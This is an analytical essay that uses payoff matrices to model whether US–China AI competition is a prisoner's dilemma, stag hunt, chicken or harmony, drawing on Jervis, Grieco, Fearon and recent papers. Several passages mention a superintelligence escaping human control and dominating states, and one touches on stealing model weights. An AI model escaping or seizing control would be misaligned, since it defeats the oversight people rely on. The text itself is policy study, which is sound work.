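# Fear of a rival's dominance and fear of losing control: how each changes the game between AI powers

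## Two fears and four games

Analysts of the AI competition between the United States and China often use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They usually focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the superintelligence that might follow it, which would far exceed them. In the simplest models, each state makes a single decision, whether to race (speed up frontier AI development at the expense of safety) or restrain (develop more slowly and carefully).

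The analysts agree on the choice and disagree about the game. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control arrangement for superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because the incentive to break out of it, and the fear that others will, are too great. That is the reasoning of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. A philosophy teacher's 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quotes Aschenbrenner in order to disagree. If the chance of catastrophe is high enough, the essay argues, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side would rather hold back so long as the other does too. (The essay's alternative to racing is stricter than restraint as defined above: neither side builds superintelligence at all.)

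*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt from one model. In the model, exactly one of two countries builds AGI. Going faster improves a country's odds of being that one, but it also exposes both countries to a shared catastrophic loss. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from going faster exceeds the loss, while the payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt if the loss is larger. Which game the countries are playing therefore depends on what each government thinks it stands to win and lose, and in particular on what it fears.

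### The two fears

A state that fears rival dominance sees the other state gaining a decisive lead as the worst possible outcome. For a state that fears losing control, the worst outcome is an AI system that no state controls and that harms all of them. Dominance benefits one state at the other's expense, so it matters a great deal who gets there first, whereas an uncontrolled system ruins both states regardless of which one built it.

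In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) treat being overtaken by a rival as a danger familiar from past arms races and loss of control as a new one. They argue that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy of international relations with a hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escaped human control might end up at the top.

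One state can hold both fears. Only one outcome can be the worst, but racing and restraining both have uncertain outcomes, and a state that restrains alone runs both risks. The rival's hurried programme may succeed and leave the rival dominant, or it may go wrong and leave nobody in control. Leaders who fear both outcomes have to weigh how likely each is and how bad it would be. Published models do not always separate the two fears clearly. The shared cost that Abraham and colleagues use covers uncontrolled AGI, the misuse of AI to make weapons, and instability between great powers.

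### Reading a payoff matrix

A payoff matrix is a table with a row for each choice one state can make and a column for each choice its rival can make. Each cell shows what each state gets from that pair of choices. When each state has two choices, the table has four cells, and four numbers are enough to fill it if the states are alike.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | R, R | S, T |
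| **State races** | T, S | P, P |

Each cell lists the state's own payoff first and the rival's second. A state's payoff is R (reward) when both show restraint, T (temptation) when it alone races, S (sucker's payoff) when it alone shows restraint, and P (punishment) when both race. A state prefers outcomes in which its own payoff is higher.

If the rival restrains, the state is choosing between R and T. If the rival races, it is choosing between S and P. A choice that is better in both cases is dominant, and the state can make it without predicting what its rival will do. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of choices from which neither state gains by changing its own choice alone, though the outcome can be bad for both. Equilibria can be found by checking, for each cell, whether either state would do better by switching while the other's choice stays fixed.

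In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis separated offensive from defensive incentives to abandon cooperation. A state has an offensive incentive to race when T is greater than R, since it then gains by racing against a rival who is holding back. It has a defensive incentive when P is greater than S, since it then loses by holding back while the rival races. A state may have both incentives, either one alone, or neither, which gives four games.

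### The four orderings

Each number below is 6, the value for mutual restraint, adjusted for what a state is likely to win or lose from racing and for the risk of catastrophe that racing creates.

| Game | R | T | S | P | Better choice if the rival restrains | Better choice if the rival races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Race | Race | Both race |
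| Stag hunt | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Restrain | Race | Both restrain; both race |
| Chicken | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | Race | Restrain | Either state races while the other restrains |
| Harmony | 6 | 5 | 1 | −1 | Restrain | Restrain | Both restrain |

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker named it. Two suspects are held in separate rooms. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both serve longer if both inform than if both keep quiet. In the AI version, two states each choose between restraint and racing. Mutual restraint is worth 6 to each, but either can get 7 by racing while the other restrains. A state that restrains alone gets 3, so it does better to race too, which gives each state 5. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, though both states prefer mutual restraint. Trust alone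 does not help, because each state gains by racing even when it is certain the other will restrain.

The stag hunt comes from a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters have surrounded a stag and will all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but any one of them can chase a passing rabbit, which gives him a light meal and lets the stag escape. Mutual restraint again gives each state 6, but a state that breaks away now gets only 5, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, since a state that restrains alone drops from 3 to 1. If only one state races, it gets 5 and the other gets 1, and either could do better by switching. The racer would get 6 by restraining, and the other would get 3 by racing. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but doubt about whether the other will restrain can keep them from it.

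In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a collision is the worst result for both. If both states race, each gets 1, and either could get 3 by restraining instead. If both restrain, each gets 6, and either could get 7 by racing. The stable outcomes are those in which one state races and the other restrains, because the racer would fall from 7 to 6 by restraining and the other would fall from 3 to 1 by racing. Mutual restraint breaks down because each state wants the other to give way, and if neither does, they end up in mutual racing, which is the collision.

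In Harmony, restraint is the dominant strategy. A state gets 6 by restraining and 5 by racing if its rival restrains, and 1 by restraining and −1 by racing if its rival races. A state that is racing would therefore gain by stopping, even if its rival kept racing. Mutual restraint is the only stable outcome, and nothing keeps the states from reaching it.

Definitions of this last game, harmony, vary. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, uses the term when a state prefers restraining alone to racing alone (S > T). The numbers above don't meet that condition, since S is 1 and T is 5. But a state can't move between those two outcomes by itself, because both states would have to change their choices. Its own decision depends on comparing R with T and S with P, and in harmony as used here, restraint has the higher payoff in both comparisons.

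All four orderings assume that both sides prefer mutual restraint (R) to mutual racing (P), which may not hold. Oye calls it deadlock when at least one side prefers mutual racing. Coordination then offers no common gain, and Oye advises students of international conflict to suspect deadlock before asking why states failed to act on a mutual interest. Deadlock is a real possibility for AI. In the model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, it occurs when the chance of catastrophe is low enough and losing the race is less bad than winning it is good. Two governments that both believed these conditions held would have nothing to negotiate about, at least on the pace of development.

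Scholars used these games to study world politics well before anyone applied them to AI. Glenn Snyder compared the prisoner's dilemma and chicken as models of international politics in a 1971 article. Kenneth Waltz had already used Rousseau's stag hunt to illustrate how states fail to realise interests they share, and Jervis then compared it with the prisoner's dilemma and explained how armed states in a stag hunt rank the possible outcomes. They most prefer cooperation and disarmament, followed by keeping a high level of arms while the others disarm, then an arms competition with a high risk of war, and last being disarmed while others are armed.

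Oye holds that in a game played once, only the order of the payoffs matters, not the size of the gaps between them. This is right for locating equilibria, since replacing 7 with 70 in the prisoner's dilemma leaves the equilibrium in the same cell. It is less convincing when a state has to guess what its rival will do, because the gaps determine how much it loses if it guesses wrong. Jervis observes that a hunter who will starve if he misses a meal is likely to go after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. He ranks the outcomes the same way a well-fed hunter does, but he has more to lose if he is wrong about his companions.

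### Payoffs are beliefs

The numbers in a matrix stand for what leaders believe, because leaders act on their beliefs. Jervis notes that decision makers may feel more or less vulnerable than their situation warrants, and the American argument over the hydrogen bomb is an example. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. The two camps put very different values on S, even though they were considering the same weapon and the same rival.

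Sometimes an analysis leaves out a payoff. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It ranked three cases. Britain could build alone and gain a defensive advantage (T), Russia could build alone and gain an offensive one (S), or both could build and cancel each other out after spending a good deal of money (P). The memorandum recommended building. As Jervis notes, it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build (R). Its readers could see a defensive incentive to build, but without R they could not tell whether Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

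Suppose two governments both think they face the prisoner's dilemma in the table, while the true payoffs are those of the stag hunt. Both race, expecting 5, and both get 3, although mutual restraint would have held if they had known the true payoffs. The opposite error can be harmless for a while. Two governments that mistake a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt may settle on mutual restraint and get 6 each, until one of them notices that racing would yield 7. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to be too complacent about AI, since they have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, and so underestimate the danger of losing control. The two governments may also make different mistakes. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the benefits and risks in the same way, but acknowledge that differing perceptions would change the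 expected payoffs and therefore the choices.

### What a single table leaves out

In these games, both states choose once, without seeing the other's choice, and then receive their payoffs. The games therefore cannot represent preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. A model of preventive war needs at least two periods, a shift of power between them, and a reason why the rising state cannot credibly promise to behave. Jervis's reason is that leaders who are satisfied with the status quo today cannot commit their future selves or their successors to the same policy.

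Fear of rival dominance is the obvious motive for such an attack. Rendall and colleagues write that states that feared a rival's decisive advantage have launched preventive wars. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but think the danger would rise if the rival's leading AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

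*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds such complications in stages. It starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage even though mutual cooperation would yield the most economic growth. It then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition more intense and less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model also includes accumulating existential and systemic risks, such as misaligned AI.

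## Relative gains and how decisive an AI lead would be

The payoffs in the four games measure what a state gets for itself, but a state that fears a rival's dominance also cares about what the rival gets. If a trade deal makes one country 10 richer and its partner 20 richer, both have gained in absolute terms, but the first has lost ground to the second. Relative gains are gains measured against what the rival gets. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about how far concern about relative gains keeps states from cooperating.

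### Why a state would count its rival's gains

The argument grew out of work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane and other liberal institutionalists used to show how self-interested states could cooperate without a world government to enforce their promises. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, objected that they had misunderstood how anarchy affects states. Kenneth Waltz had observed that states that feel insecure ask who will gain more from a deal, because a partner that gains twice as much may use the surplus to damage or destroy them. Grieco concluded that a state will refuse or abandon even a deal that brings it large absolute gains if it expects its partners to gain more.

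In Grieco's formula for this idea, a state values an outcome at V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that Grieco's formula allows some deals that his verbal rule rejects. Suppose a state expects 25 from an arrangement and its partner expects 60. By the verbal rule, the state refuses. By the formula, with k at 0.7, the arrangement is worth 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout also complained that Grieco had overlooked what happens without a deal. A state may hate an ally gaining more than it does and still join the alliance if that saves it from destruction by a common enemy. Similarly, a government has to compare an AI agreement that favours its rival with having no agreement,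 and a government that fears losing control will think badly of having none.

Two states could have the same k even if one likes to be ahead and the other has no interest in rank but fears what a stronger rival could make it do. Grieco had the fearful state in mind. He allowed that some states may pursue the highest rank for its own sake, but he held that all states are "defensive positionalists", which watch the gap because they fear that others will pull ahead.

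The difference matters because fear responds to circumstances, while a taste for being ahead may not. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face, not to differences in what they want. On this account, states worry about a rival's gains when the rival could turn an advantage into force. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a university teacher of international relations, credits Powell with spotting that both sides had assumed a degree of concern for relative gains and treated it as a cause, when it was an effect they should have explained. Fearon (1997), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, gives an example of how the concern arises. States bargain over territory by threatening war, and territory gained now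 can strengthen a state's army later.

Force can't fully explain disputes over relative gains, since governments also have them when nobody expects a war. Grieco cites studies of the European Economic and Monetary Union, which broke down between 1972 and 1976. Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they were carrying too much of the burden and West Germany was getting too much of the benefit. But they may not have been concerned about the gap at all. As the 2024 essay points out, when states divide a fixed good, a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other. Each then appears to resent the other's gain when it only wants a bigger share.

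Money can settle disputes of that kind. Norway became more favorable to a proposed Nordic economic arrangement in 1968–70 partly because Sweden offered most of the capital for a development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry. A state that fears domination is harder to compensate, because a rival strong enough to dominate it could take the compensation back.

### Putting a weight on the rival's payoff

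A slightly simpler formula shows how concern for relative gains changes the four games. In it, a state values each outcome at its own payoff minus h times its rival's payoff. If h is zero, the state cares only about its own payoff, and if h is one, it cares only about the difference between the two payoffs.

In the stag hunt, mutual restraint gives each state 6, so it is now worth 6 − 6h. A state that races alone gets 5 while its rival gets 1, so racing alone is worth 5 − h. As h rises, the value of mutual restraint falls six times as fast as the value of racing alone, and at h = 0.2 both are worth 4.8. Above 0.2, a state does better by racing even if it is sure that its rival will restrain itself. Racing was already the better response to a rival that races, so it is now the dominant strategy. Both states still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing for any h below 1, so the game has become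 a prisoner's dilemma.

Chicken changes at a different point, when h is one third. A state that shows restraint while its rival races gets 3 and the rival gets 7, which is worth 3 − 7h to the state, while mutual racing is worth 1 − h. Above one third, a state prefers mutual racing to restraint against a racing rival, so chicken too becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Harmony goes through both changes. Once h passes 0.2, a state gains by racing against a restrained rival, which makes the game chicken, and once h passes one third, racing becomes dominant.

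Grieco's formula ranks outcomes in the same order as this one when h equals k/(1 + k). The threshold of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a k of 0.25, and one third corresponds to a k of 0.5. Lieshout's k of 0.7 is higher than both, yet a state with that k would still accept less than half of what its partner gets. A state that is quite generous by Grieco's standard could therefore still undermine cooperation in a stag hunt.

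In Grieco's version, a catastrophic loss of control that harms both states equally lowers V but leaves the gap between them unchanged. The more weight a state puts on the gap, the less this shared loss counts by comparison. A government that cared only about the gap would be indifferent to ruin, provided its rival suffered equally. That might describe someone with an extreme taste for being ahead, but it cannot describe a government that watches the gap because it wants to survive.

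Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation much less than realists had supposed. In his account, it impedes cooperation between two states, but has far less effect if the game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still when there are more than two competitors. A weight of only 0.2 was enough to spoil the stag hunt above because restraint beat racing by a single point. The threshold is (R − T)/(R − S), which is what a state gives up by breaking mutual restraint, divided by what its rival loses when it does. If T were 3 instead of 5, racing would not be dominant until the weight h passed 0.6, so restraint is harder to undermine when the common gains from it are large.

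The number of competitors is less reassuring. When many states compete, one that refuses a deal because its partner would gain more may fall behind everyone else, so it has a reason to accept. But with only the United States and China near the frontier of AI, each has one rival to watch, and Snidal agrees that relative gains matter in that case.

Economists have begun to use similar terms for AI. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give each country a utility equal to its own AI capability minus a rivalry coefficient, ψ, times its rival's capability. The enmity parameter of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which measures how much one developer minds another's success, is similar. The coefficient ψ resembles h but is narrower. Under h, any improvement in the rival's position is a loss, whereas under ψ a rival does no harm by making its AI safer without making it more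 capable. The utility function also has no term for catastrophe, so it can represent the fear of a rival's dominance but gives a country no reason to slow down for safety.

### Decisiveness as a number

If Powell is right, the difference between the payoffs for being first and second matters most. Suppose that difference is 8, and that a state which races alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent. Its expected payoff rises by a quarter of 8, which is 2, and its rival's falls by 2. The increase of 2 is the racing gain (g), the expected advantage a state gets from racing, before counting the risk of catastrophe. In the stag hunt, that risk lowers each state's payoff by 3 once either races. The lone racer gets 6 + 2 − 3, or 5, and the state that restrains gets 6 − 2 − 3, or 1. If both race, their chances are even again and each gets 3.

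The table changes the difference between first and second place and holds everything else fixed. R is 6 and P is 3 throughout.

| First place is better than second by | Racing gain (g) | T | S | Racing is dominant if h is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 4 | 7 | −1 | Dominant even when h is 0 |

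When the difference is 4, the states can still show restraint even if they are quite envious of each other. When it is 16, they are in a prisoner's dilemma even if neither cares at all about the other's payoff. A state that doesn't value being ahead for its own sake will still race if it believes that coming second would be bad enough and that racing would make that outcome less likely.

### The case for a decisive lead

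A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they set out the reasoning of those who favour it. On that reasoning, AGI could do most or all of the work that people do, so a state that controlled it could put vast numbers of AI workers onto science, industry and weapons. Its economy and technology would outgrow everyone else's, which would give it military superiority.

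On its own, this growth would be gradual, and a rival a few months behind would go through it a few months later. Many who think a short lead could be decisive expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, the better systems that result speed it up again, and so on. The leader's advantage would then grow with each round, so a project that was slightly ahead at the start could be far ahead by the time its rival reached the same starting point.

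Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), lists the advantages that advocates of AGI have said it could give a state. They include military and cyber power that no other state could withstand, defences able to stop even a large nuclear attack, economic growth fast enough to transform the distribution of power, and tools of information control that could reprogramme a rival's political system.

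The nuclear part of that list matters most for the United States and China. Each deters the other with second-strike forces, weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could then destroy the attacker's cities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might undermine these forces. Better analysis of intelligence could reveal where a country keeps its warheads, missiles and submarines. Fast autonomous weapons could knock out the forces or their command systems. A leading country that could do this and shoot down the few surviving missiles would no longer have to fear retaliation.

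### Fearon's case against it

In another chapter of the same collection, James Fearon argues that AGI (in which he includes superintelligence) won't undo the effects of nuclear weapons. He starts from Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating the enemy's army.

North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion, although it has a minuscule economy and only 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's. In a world without nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. American superiority in warheads, soldiers and wealth has not noticeably helped Washington to make the Kim regime stop its weapons programme. Fearon compares great-power conflicts before the bomb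 to wrestling matches, which strength decides, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more about the outcome may win.

This weakens the link that Fearon himself described in 1997. An AI boom might well make a state richer and its army stronger. But that strength would not let it take a nuclear-armed rival's territory or replace its government, so the rival would have less reason to see the gain as a threat.

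To escape mutual vulnerability, a state would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chances of success. The defender can also add decoys cheaply. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon draws on, thinks that combining data from the many sensors involved may be computationally intractable. A cyberattack on command systems might work for a time, but the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems came back. Defenders can also isolate those systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do today.

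Fearon argues partly that some things are impossible for any intelligence. If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, an AI cannot predict the choice because it lacks the necessary information. For the same reason, Fearon expects that AI will not be able to pick next week's winning lottery numbers. Good ideas also need factories, budgets and armed services to carry them out. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires thousands of decisions by people who disagree about them.

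Missile defence faces worse obstacles. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and attackers can build more of them or add decoys. Even if a shield stopped every missile, a nuclear state could smuggle small bombs into the defender's country and leave them there. Smugglers move huge quantities of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against Russian airfields. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself.

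Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he complains that if people may credit AGI with any power they like, they can always invent a threat that no policy would stop. He adds that if AGI did bring godlike powers, it would make little sense to race for them, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

I find no weakness in the logic of the North Korean example, but the argument does need time.

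Most countermeasures take years to put in place, and an intelligence explosion might leave less time than that. Fearon replies that the attacker's new weapons also need engineering, production and training, and Mueller likewise assumes that armed forces and economies would take more than a few years to absorb AGI. This argument is weaker for cyberattacks, which don't need factories. Fearon concedes that a state able to remove every intrusion from its own systems while disabling its enemy's systems could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while, but he does not know whether this is realistic.

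Losing the race could also be harmful without leading to conquest. Fearon accepts that better targeting might help China to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that any threat to second-strike forces would set off expensive and dangerous efforts to restore them. His argument therefore moves the two states up the table, towards smaller differences between first and second place, but not to zero. Because he takes no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, a government persuaded by him would have less reason to fear its rival but as much reason as before to fear losing control. That change can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

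### Would anyone get far enough ahead?

Even if a large enough lead would be decisive, the leader has to obtain one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level, AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone at the level below. But progress may be more continuous, and AI at level 30 might give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15 but not over one at level 29.

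They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who infer from earlier general-purpose technologies that states are unlikely to turn AI quickly into military dominance. Military strength depends largely on having many of the right weapons, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast even a very intelligent system could build them. On this view, a lead would be decisive only if it were sudden and large enough to get around a rival's nuclear deterrent.

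Whether such a lead can open up depends partly on how AI improves. If each increase in data and computing power brings a smaller improvement than the last, the leader has to work harder for each step and its followers can catch up more easily. Better algorithms are the main reason to expect the opposite. An AI system that found more efficient ways to train its successor might keep extending the lead without more data or chips, unless those discoveries also became harder to make. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open which will happen. A follower three months behind is close if progress gets harder for the leader, but may be unable to catch up if AI keeps improving its own training.

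Followers can also steal. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. One widely used scale has five levels of security, of which only the highest would protect a company against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025 and thought that a few months of quick fixes would not get them to 4 or 5. A thief still needs the skill to use and improve the model. Theft also yields the model that existed on the day of the theft, which would be a smaller prize if the leader were improving its systems every week. (A follower might instead try to stop the leader by sabotage or attack.)

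A cheaper method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower can collect these outputs through the access the developer sells to customers, without breaking into anything. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

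The dispute is partly about how much distillation explains the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. An unnamed American official quoted by Reuters said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap is narrowing (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

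These accounts have different implications for how long an American lead would last. If distillation is the main cause, the gap should widen when American companies block it or stop releasing their best models, because a follower can't distil a model it can't access. If Chinese developers owe more to their own research, secrecy will do less to prolong the lead. Leading laboratories already have stronger models than the ones they sell, so the gap between public models may not be the one that matters. A lead of some months is consistent with both Fearon's view and the fear of an intelligence explosion. It looks too short to be decisive at the present pace of progress, but those who argue for racing expect that pace to increase.

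The size of the prize also depends on how the follower would fare. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, believing that China would put it to better use. Espionage would then serve them better than attacking American projects. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict, which would make second place more comfortable. They also think it might let states make binding commitments, though states could use these to coerce as well as to cooperate. A state that expected to share in the abundance, and trusted the leader not to coerce it, would see much less difference between winning and losing.

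### When leaders believe in a decisive lead

Even if Fearon is right about what AGI could do, his argument may have little influence on the race. Mueller argues that deterrence and stability depend less on the actual pace of progress and the actual consequences of reaching AGI first than on what decision-makers believe about them. The collection's editors add that a disarming strike made possible by AGI may be a technical fantasy, but a state could still attack a rival that it believed was about to become capable of one.

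Such beliefs can also keep a race going when neither side attacks. If two governments think first place is better than second by 16, when the true figure is 4, they will race even though the game is really a stag hunt, as in the earlier example of mistaken payoffs. Neither would discover its mistake by watching the other, because a rival that races out of fear looks the same as one that races to dominate.

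*Keep the Future Human* (2023) asserts that fear of a rival's insurmountable advantage already drives military and intelligence leaders, mostly in private. Outsiders have no good way to check this. It also says that the fear usually comes with a belief that the state that builds AGI will be able to control it. A leader who doubted this would expect less from winning, and so would have less reason to race even if a controllable AGI would be decisive.

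Governments may find it hard to correct false beliefs about a rival's progress. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the mere perception that an adversary is months from AGI could destabilise international order, because states would act on rumours. Inspectors can look for nuclear facilities, but AGI development happens in commercial data centres, where it is very hard for outsiders to tell what a company is training or how close it is to succeeding.

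## How the risks from rival projects add up

Two governments that both fear losing control of AI can still disagree about how much danger a second racing project adds. If the United States is already racing, China's joining in might double the chance of catastrophe or barely change it. The safety a state gains by holding back depends on how much risk its own project would add.

The first racer's risk (c) is each state's expected loss from catastrophe when one state races. The second racer's risk (d) is each state's additional expected loss when the other races too. Each is a probability multiplied by L, the loss a state would suffer in a catastrophe, and both exclude any risk that remains when nobody races. A state that restrains avoids an expected loss of c if its rival also restrains, and d if its rival races. In the stag hunt of the earlier sections, c is 3 and d is 0.

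### Ways of combining risks

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that individual efforts can combine into a public good in several ways. His main example, as Brooks recounts in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, was a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along a stretch of coast, but the sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone. The least careful inhabitant therefore determines how well the whole island is protected, which is the weakest-link rule. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses city walls to explain two other rules. A wall may be as strong as the total effort of its builders (the sum rule), or a city may have several walls of which only the highest matters (the best-shot rule).

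*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) finds examples of all three in AI safety. Standards for testing AI resemble a sum because they need contributions from many countries. Monitoring is a weakest-link problem because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, much as a disease can spread from one poorly monitored country. A breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, would be a best shot because everyone could use it once somebody had found it.

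The table gives illustrative numbers for these rules and for two others that may suit rival AI projects better.

| Rule | Risk if one races | Risk if both race | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 10% | 10% | 0.10L | 0 |
| Sum | 10% | 20% | 0.10L | 0.10L |
| Best shot | 0% | 10% | 0 | 0.10L |
| Independent risks | 10% | 19% | 0.10L | 0.09L |
| Risks that feed on each other | 2% | 30% | 0.02L | 0.28L |

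Under the weakest-link rule, one careless project creates the whole 10 per cent risk, and a second, equally careless project adds nothing. A state therefore cannot reduce the risk by being careful if its rival is careless. Abraham and colleagues use this rule in their model, in which both countries suffer a fixed loss as soon as either accelerates, even if the cautious country finishes first. They acknowledge that the game would change if acceleration by both countries made a catastrophe more likely than acceleration by one.

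If the risks are independent, each racing project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. When both states race, the chance that neither project causes one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so the total risk is 19 per cent. The careful state's restraint now removes nine percentage points of risk when its rival races, almost as much as the ten it removes when its rival restrains. With L at 30, c, for when the rival restrains, is still 3, as in the stag hunt, but d, for when the rival races, is 2.7. Because d now exceeds the racing gain of 2, the game changes from a stag hunt to harmony.

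A careful state fares best under the best-shot rule, since one careful project protects both states. But the careful state has to share what it discovers, and it may not want to. Blomquist and colleagues observe that safety research can also make AI more capable. Better tools for interpreting a model, for example, might help its developers both supervise it and build a more powerful one. A government that fears a rival's dominance has a reason to keep such tools to itself.

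In the last row, a lone racer is fairly safe because it can stop when a test goes badly, while two racers each fear that stopping would hand victory to the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and that measuring a system's risks is much less useful when its developer is racing. Their argument also applies to a lone racer, so it doesn't by itself show that d is larger than c. For d to be larger, a second racer must make the first one more reckless.

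The rules also differ in how likely a state is to leave the effort to others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which people did this least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a neighbour's high dyke does not protect someone whose own dyke is low. Varian shows that each party then matches the other's effort, up to the level it would want for itself, so equilibria range from no effort to the most that the less willing party would choose. A state facing a weakest-link risk therefore has good reason to be careful if the others are careful too, but little reason otherwise.

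The differences grow with more than two projects. Five independent projects at 10 per cent each have a combined risk of 41 per cent, because the chance that all five avoid catastrophe is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. The fifth project adds 6.6 percentage points, so even a latecomer's restraint is worth having. Under the weakest-link rule, five projects at 10 per cent each still have a combined risk of 10 per cent. But projects are rarely equally careless, and Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more parties join if some find care more burdensome than others. A larger group is likely to include a more careless member.

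### A race in which teams choose their own risk

So far each project's risk has been a fixed number, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) it depends on the competition. In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk, because the other teams never finish.

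A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

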